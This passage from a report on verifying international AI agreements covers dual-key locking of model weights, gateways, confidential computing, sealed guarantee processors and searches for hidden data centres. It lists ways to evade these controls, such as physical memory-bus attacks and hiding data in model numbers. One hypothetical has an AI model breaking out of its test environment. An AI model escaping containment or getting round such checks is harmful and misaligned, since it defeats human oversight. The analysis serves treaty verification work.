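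1. Before training starts, each side gives the boundary hardware a public key. Both sides confirm that the hardware will use these keys, since the encrypted file alone won't show which keys locked it.
2. When training ends, the hardware encrypts the model under both keys and sends it out. The operator can store and copy the locked file freely.
3. One copy goes to a neutral facility, a data centre run by a third state or an international body. Both sides have inspected it and keep monitoring it. Each side sends the key to its own layer, encrypted so that only the machine that will run the tests can read it.
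4. That machine unlocks the model and tests it. The operator doesn't see the verifier's test questions, and the verifier doesn't see the model.
5. The facility tells both sides whether the model passed, then erases its copy.
6. If the model passed, the verifier sends the operator the key to the outer layer, and the operator unlocks its own stored copy. It can then destroy its private key, so that nobody can open any locked copies that remain elsewhere.

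Locking outgoing data with both parties' keys gives the verifier confidence that the operator can't move an untested model to other computers and use it there. It also gives the operator confidence that the verifier can't read the model, even if the verifier steals a copy. Because a locked copy is useless without both keys, neither side has to guard every disk and cable outside the boundary, but they do have to guard the neutral facility, where the model is briefly readable. Harack and colleagues know of no publicly available, robust way to secure such a building.

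The earlier methods check whether the operator keeps to a restriction, whereas the lock enforces it. In covert-adversary terms, hashing and sampling raise *p*, the chance of detection, while the lock reduces *G*, the gain from cheating. An operator who smuggles out a locked model cannot use it. The lock helps most when *G* is so large that no penalty would deter the operator.

However, the lock restricts only data leaving the cluster, so an operator could still run the untested model inside the cluster that trained it and use its answers. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to stop readable answers from leaving the cluster until the tests were over.

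### The power to withhold a key

The verifier can refuse to release its key, for example if the test results are inconsistent. Harack and colleagues see this as useful pressure. A large model takes a great deal of computing time to produce, so the operator has a strong reason to resolve the problem quickly. But a rival could use the same power to delay a competitor's best model on a pretext. An accidental fault in the tests would also harm the operator more than before, since it would have to do without its model while the two sides investigated.

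A deadline in the agreement would help, but if the verifier ignored it, the key would still be unavailable. For hardware licences, which raise the same problem, Harack and colleagues suggest spreading control among several parties with methods such as secret sharing. Suppose the key to the verifier's layer is 5. The boundary hardware draws a line that starts at a height of 5 and rises by 3 with each step. It gives the operator the height after one step (8), the verifier the height after two (11) and a neutral body the height after three (14). Any two of them can work out the line and trace it back to 5. One height alone fits lines with many starting points, and in practical schemes every possible key is equally likely to someone who holds only one share.

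With this arrangement, the operator and the neutral body could open the outer layer if the verifier refused unfairly. The verifier and the neutral body could also open it, but the operator's layer would still protect the model. The verifier would have to accept that a biased neutral body could help the operator release an untested model. Requiring every party's share would avoid that, but it would give each party a veto, and an attacker could lock the model permanently by destroying a single share.

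If the agreement ends while a model is locked, Harack and colleagues presume that the operator never gets access to it and has to train it again. That is true only if the cluster erased the unencrypted original, or if the original exists only inside hardware that the operator can't open without destroying it. Otherwise, the operator can disconnect the boundary hardware and copy the original from the cluster, which the verifier would notice but couldn't prevent.

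The neutral facility has a similar weakness, because its host state could seize it. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the facility's computers without the other's consent.

### What to lock, and what it costs

A company can't lock the answers it sends to customers, so a data centre that serves a model has to send some data in readable form. The boundary hardware would then need to distinguish answers from model weights. Software on the AI chips can do this fairly easily if both sides trust it, because it controls which part of memory holds the weights. A gateway outside the chips has access only to packets, and an operator could disguise pieces of a model as text. The gateway could avoid this problem by encrypting everything, the option from Harack and colleagues mentioned earlier.

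A cluster that only trains models and has no customers could realistically lock everything it sends out, and the operator could serve approved models from another site. But engineers need to follow a training run, and some training lets the model use outside tools such as web search. These uses need a readable channel, with limits like those on the reporting server or the gateway. Without such limits, a model could leak through that channel, however strong the lock on the main file. Encryption also can't stop someone from asking a model many questions and training an imitation on the answers.

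The amount of computing needed depends on where the encryption happens. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a standard encryption method needs about 75 simple operations per byte. They compare this with an Nvidia H100, which can do almost 2,000 trillion such operations a second.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
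|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and the rest of the server | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |
| Between the chip and its neighbours | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| Between the chip and its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |

Encrypting data at the boundary of a building takes much less computation. The data centre in the earlier storage example, with 100,000 chips, would send out 320 gigabits per second. By the same estimate, encrypting all of that twice would take about 0.3% of the capacity of one H100. The main disadvantage of encrypting everything at the boundary is therefore that customers couldn't read their answers.

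Encryption also causes delays inside a cluster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the links between four B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18%, and small writes between chips took about four times as long. The small writes matter most for AI models that split their work among many specialised parts on different chips.

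### An external gateway

The encryption could happen in a gateway outside the chips, in a secure processor beside each chip, or in the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues find on-chip mechanisms attractive because they are close to the computation and potentially hard to tamper with. But any new feature takes years to reach enough chips, and manufacturers would resist the inspections that rival states would want. External hardware works with existing chips and is easier for both sides to verify.

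Each side could supply its own unit to apply one of the two layers of encryption, though Harack and colleagues don't specify the gateway's internal design. The operator's unit would encrypt the data first and the verifier's unit would encrypt the result, so the verifier's unit would never receive readable data. If it contained a hidden transmitter, it could reveal when the operator sent files and how large they were, but not what they contained. This is a considerable advantage over the hash processor described earlier, which reads all the traffic. For incoming data, the two units would remove the layers in the opposite order.

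The verifier still has to trust that nobody has altered its unit inside the operator's building and that data has no other way out. Like the reporting server's monitor, the gateway would have to fix the size and timing of what it sends. Releasing the verifier's key unlocks everything in the file, including anything the tests missed. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might hide data in the last digits of numbers, as a builder could with seismic readings, and a model contains billions of numbers.

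The basic components already exist. According to Petrie and Aarne, modern network cards can process up to 800 gigabits per second and have circuits that encrypt data as it passes through. But no version has yet been jointly examined, installed and protected by rival states. An operator willing to break the agreement openly can also bypass the gateway if the cluster still holds an unencrypted copy of the model.

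### Confidential computing on existing chips

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data. It relies on remote attestation, in which the chip hashes the software when a program starts and signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone far away can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

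To lock a model in this way, both sides would read and approve a program that uses both their keys to encrypt every model it saves. The chips would then attest that they were running this program. The program handles the weights directly, so it can lock them while leaving customers' answers readable. The parties have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, the secrecy of its built-in key, and a large amount of software.

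The technology is on sale but still developing. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked only within a single server. The 2026 benchmark shows that encrypted links between several chips now work. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne called the existing tools a patchwork and said that extending them to a whole data centre would require new protocols and precise standards. The US standards agency's guidance on protecting cloud data with this technology, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), was still an initial public draft in May 2026.

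Attestation can prove that a chip is running the approved program, but it can't make the operator run that program. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could use other software. Enforcing use of the approved program would require something outside the chips, such as a gateway, to block data from any machine that failed to attest.

The more serious weakness is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device inserted between a server's memory and its socket. Both exploit the fact that when current processors store the same data twice at the same address, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats and use such patterns to work out secrets. The reporting server avoided this problem by using a different nonce for every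 message. Fixing the problem in these processors requires changing the hardware.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that a physical attack on the memory bus succeeded against encrypted data in use. AMD plans no fix because its technology was not designed to resist physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large AI models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, also excludes physical attacks from the threats it covers.

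That is a reasonable choice for a cloud company's customers. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres are more resistant to such attacks, because an attacker has to reach the machine. Under a treaty, though, the operator employs the guards and might also want to attack. An operator who extracted a chip's attestation key could sign false reports, and the verifier could not recognise them from the signatures alone. Confidential computing is therefore much more convincing if the verifier also has seals and cameras around the machines.

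### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would build those physical protections into the computer. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strictest version, all data entering or leaving the enclosure pass through this processor, so the AI chip doesn't need to be trusted. The processor could encrypt a model before it left so that only certain other FlexHEG devices could decrypt it. A state could then use a rival's model on its own premises without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

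Petrie and Aarne explain how such devices would form an encrypted cluster. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved recipients, either in a local table or from an outside authority that can refuse permission. The processor then creates a symmetric key for its outgoing data and sends each recipient a separately encrypted copy of that key. A device that isn't an approved recipient can receive the traffic but can't read it.

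Using one key per sender keeps the system manageable. If 1,000 devices all communicate with one another, they need 1,000 keys, whereas one key per pair would require 499,500. But a single compromised device has the keys of every device that sends to it, so it can read their traffic and forge messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the compromised device from reading traffic.

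The enclosure protects these keys. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, and it could also destroy the AI chip, for instance with a voltage surge. This option would be the strongest of the three against an operator who openly leaves the agreement, since breaking into the hardware would destroy what the operator wanted from it. But Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device. An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and any opening for air or liquid is a potential way in.

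FlexHEGs are the least mature option. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use, which is much simpler than encrypting all of a chip's traffic. They estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEGs would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card in existing servers could be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the card from the AI chips than to separate a built-in FlexHEG.

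Some versions would also let a party stop the whole machine from working by withholding a key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block its chip unless the owner installed an approved update, perhaps every three months. Requiring several states to approve each update would make it harder for one of them to abuse this power. A version that only verified claims would avoid the risk of abuse, but it would not lock anything. States that make their own chips could still leave the arrangement gradually by producing chips without the device.

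Rival states would also need to agree on the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial designs would be adequate, because companies develop them quickly and to resist less determined attackers. Each device could instead have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the cost of the security measures from about 5% to 10% of the chips' cost.

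They propose that inspectors test one finished device in every thousand, which would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. As with the warhead devices, sampling is unlikely to catch a single altered unit, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. A gateway around the building would help, because a model extracted from its enclosure would still have to get past the verifier's encryption unit.

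## Computers and links the monitor does not see

A monitor can show that one computer kept to its declared pattern, but not that the operator has no other computer breaking it. Harack and colleagues say the central challenge for controls of this kind is for the operator to show that the system under examination is the only one that matters. Even a perfect gateway could account for every byte on its cables and still miss a second cable or a second data centre.

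### Proving that something does not exist

An operator can prove that a system did something with one good piece of evidence, such as a record that matches its hash. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. But no single record can prove that there is no other system anywhere in the country, so the verifier can only search for one and fail to find it.

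How much that failure means depends on how good the search was. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and the search would find such a site 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, gives the remaining chance:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the search would find a hidden site only 10% of the time, a search that fails to find one still leaves an 18% chance that it exists, so the verifier has learned almost nothing.

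Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which inspectors deal with this problem. Inspectors start from declarations, which give them a finite list to check, then search separately for anything missing from it. They also count a scarce input that the forbidden activity needs, such as AI chips. If a state has bought a million chips and inspectors find 980,000 of them at declared sites, at most 20,000 can be elsewhere. The number could be higher if the state also makes chips in secret, although it cannot use the money and skilled staff it spends on known factories for hidden ones.

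### An honest server and a second channel

Suppose an agreement requires a government to collect reports of serious AI incidents from its companies, and a rival state, the verifier, wants to check that it does. The government declares that every report will reach its regulator through one server. The server sends one encrypted message of fixed length each hour, and sends a dummy message if there is nothing to report. The verifier installs a monitor and audits a random sample of messages.

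In March, every message leaves on time and every hash matches. The audited reports describe real but minor faults. In the same month, an AI model at one company breaks out of its test environment. The company's director tells the regulator by phone, and an official writes the report on an ordinary laptop. The server has done what the government said it would do, but the government also declared that all reports go through it. That claim was false, and monitoring the server's cable could not have revealed this.

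The sampling formula used earlier gives the chance of finding a false record among those the operator has committed to. The report on the laptop is not one of those records, so the verifier would miss it even after opening every committed message.

The verifier needs evidence from somewhere else. It could compare the reports with other traces of the same events, such as gateway records showing that a data centre suddenly stopped serving customers. The agreement could also require a data centre to get a code, which only the server can issue, before resuming work after a shutdown. Any incident that caused a shutdown would then have to go through the server, but smaller incidents would not.

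Harack and colleagues say that operators may have to find innovative ways to show that no parallel system exists, but they leave largely open how to do this. They note that data systems are physical, so an operator could show that a particular building has no other way to communicate. This would help rule out a second cable leaving a declared site, but not a laptop somewhere else.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

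*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones can work together as one.

The records for existing chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although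 it looked only for large sites.

Customs and bank records can reveal some of what the monitor does not see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers both but also describes ways to evade them. A state could make its own chips or use older ones, and shell companies could hide purchases.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

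Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier for satellite images that recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent source to compare with public listings, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

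Electricity records are less distinctive. The power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. An operator with its own generators can avoid these records. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a state's declared data centres with its power grid, but a detailed map of the grid would itself be sensitive.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

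*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme hiding place, the seabed. Putting the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there would take 75 to 100 capsules and up to 200 megawatts. In most open coastal water, satellites probably couldn't detect the heat. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the capsules to detect them, which usually means inside the waters of the state hiding them.

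Construction of an undersea data centre would be much easier to notice, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Repairs would also be a serious problem, because many common faults in large clusters need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think underground sites, or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, are more likely hiding places.

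### People who know

A large AI project is also hard to hide because many people work on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Anyone on such a project could report a violation, and a reward might encourage them to do so. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three whistleblowers who exposed misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Their information led to a $415 million settlement, and they received $83 million.

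Harack and colleagues think whistleblowing and interviews both have severe limits when the stakes are high, because a state running a secret project can staff it only with loyal people and keep witnesses away from interviewers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that AI could reduce the number of people such projects need.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden computers and links without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out, so it may prefer to keep quiet.

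A challenge inspection, in which the verifier demands to see a particular site, can settle a suspicion while revealing less about the source of that suspicion. However, the verifier first needs some idea of where to look, and it could use an inspection as a pretext to enter a sensitive site.

### Ordinary office machines

A laptop might use 50 watts, 200,000 times less than a 10-megawatt data centre, and most of the methods above were not intended to find machines that small. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because covering smaller workloads could intrude on consumer hardware. The table's judgments about office machines are therefore inferences from what each method measures.

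| Evidence | Data centre with 10,000 or more AI chips | Ordinary office machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Promising for new chips, incomplete for existing ones | Almost useless | Secret production, smuggling |
| Satellite images | Good if nobody hides the site | Useless | Underground or disguised buildings |
| Power use | Useful for checking other evidence | Useless | Private generators |
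| Intelligence | Potentially strong, but hard to judge from public sources | Possible for known targets | Using it may expose sources |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful, because many people are involved | Depends on very few people | Loyal, carefully chosen staff |
| Challenge inspections | Useful once there is a suspect site | Little use, with too many places to search | Need a lead, open to abuse |

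Harack and colleagues make a similar comparison between AI and cyber weapons. They think verifying limits on cyber weapons may be nearly impossible, because someone could create one on common hardware costing a few hundred dollars. The most powerful AI systems, however, need enormous amounts of computing and highly visible infrastructure.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research needs relatively few chips and appears harder to detect than the activities that past agreements covered. The paper suggests detection methods that mostly concern people, including secure channels for whistleblowers, surveillance of known high-risk organisations, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project.

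### Closing off a declared site

A hidden link is easier to rule out than a hidden computer, because there is a limit to how much the verifier has to search. A building has a finite number of doors, walls and cables, and inspectors can check them all. Harack and colleagues use the term digital perimeter for a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. They describe four forms:

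1. **An air gap.** The site can't send or receive any remote signals. Couriers deliver encrypted files, and the keys travel separately.
2. **Network verification.** All traffic passes through devices that record hashes for the verifier, as in the gateway described earlier. Further devices around groups of chips inside the building would mean that a cheater had to defeat at least two.
3. **A cryptographic boundary.** This applies the lock with both parties' keys, described earlier, to everything that leaves the site. The same hardware decrypts everything that enters.
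4. **Network verification and a cryptographic boundary together.** The hashes make it hard to copy data out unnoticed, and the encryption should protect any copy that does get out.

Harack and colleagues warn that an air gap is much harder to achieve than it appears. They are also unsure how anyone could reliably verify what happens inside an air-gapped site.

All four forms assume that the equipment inside has no other way to communicate, that the parties control who enters, and that nobody can bring in extra hardware. Computers also produce unintended physical signals that can carry data, so checking the cables is not enough to rule out other communication.

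Most of the work goes into making these assumptions true. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. Inspectors would then confirm that the machines and their connections match the declaration. Harack and colleagues expect them to return when the operator changes equipment, when the verifier demands a visit, and at random times.

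Between visits, the parties would monitor the portals, the few points where people and goods can pass. They could use cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors to watch for tampering without detecting what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues think data centre inspections would be less sensitive than those at missile sites. Visitors using only their own senses would learn little beyond the layout, equipment and wiring, which is what they came to check.

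The volume of traffic through the portals may be a bigger difficulty. At the failure rate used earlier for the gateway, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 35,000 hardware failures a year, and many would require a technician or a new part to enter the building. The guards also have to check what leaves, since a fingernail-sized memory card can hold a one-terabyte model.

Even a well-guarded perimeter would leave some hidden capacity in the monitored cables, so Harack and colleagues advise against relying on the perimeter alone when the verifier needs to be very certain.

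For some agreements, a good perimeter also makes undeclared computers matter less. If a model has been trained only inside a declared data centre and can't leave it, the operator can't run the model on a laptop elsewhere. A perimeter can't contain the information in an incident report in the same way, because the people who saw the incident already know it and can leave the building.

### Are partial checks worth having?

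People who favour checking declared sites despite these gaps generally assume a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if unlikely to be caught. US Secretary of State George Shultz, testifying about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he judged that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough. Wasil and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a secret site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

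Avoiding one detection method can also expose a cheater to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an operator who builds underwater to hide from satellites. The operator might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and somebody there might reveal the project.

The opposing view is that checks on declared sites achieve little if a state can build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if hidden facilities can't be found, the verifier monitors only the computing power that states choose to show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which also recommends layers of verification, explains that a rational cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on that route. Suppose the gateway would catch 95% of violations at declared sites, but searches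 would find only 20% of secret sites. The cheater will build a secret site, and raising the gateway's detection rate to 99% won't make the cheater more likely to be caught.

The 78% figure is also too optimistic if the methods fail together. A small underground site with its own generator and a loyal staff could escape detection by satellites, power records and whistleblowers at once.

This problem is worse when a violation needs fewer chips. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Their proposal would monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more, but satellites can reliably find only sites at least 625 times that size. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against relying on declared sites to enforce such a low limit.

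Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. A hundred such sites working together perfectly could reach it in a month, but they would need roughly all of the million chips that may be unaccounted for. With a limit this high, monitoring the declared sites seems well worthwhile, because it forces a cheater to obtain, power and staff a very large second system. This advantage will shrink as developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Monitoring has hardly any such advantage for the incident reports, because the second system there is a phone and a laptop.

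Koopmanschap and Barten want work to continue on finding hidden sites, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones. They don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites, where progress may be harder than on the other two tasks.

Governments faced a similar choice in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed about the number of inspections. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the largest training runs and leave out research that a few machines can do.

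There is little direct evidence on how well a determined state could hide a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say their conclusions about active concealment are very uncertain. Wasil and colleagues called in 2024 for exercises in which experts try to evade a proposed set of checks. Such exercises could help replace the invented 20% in the example above with an estimate based on actual attempts to hide.
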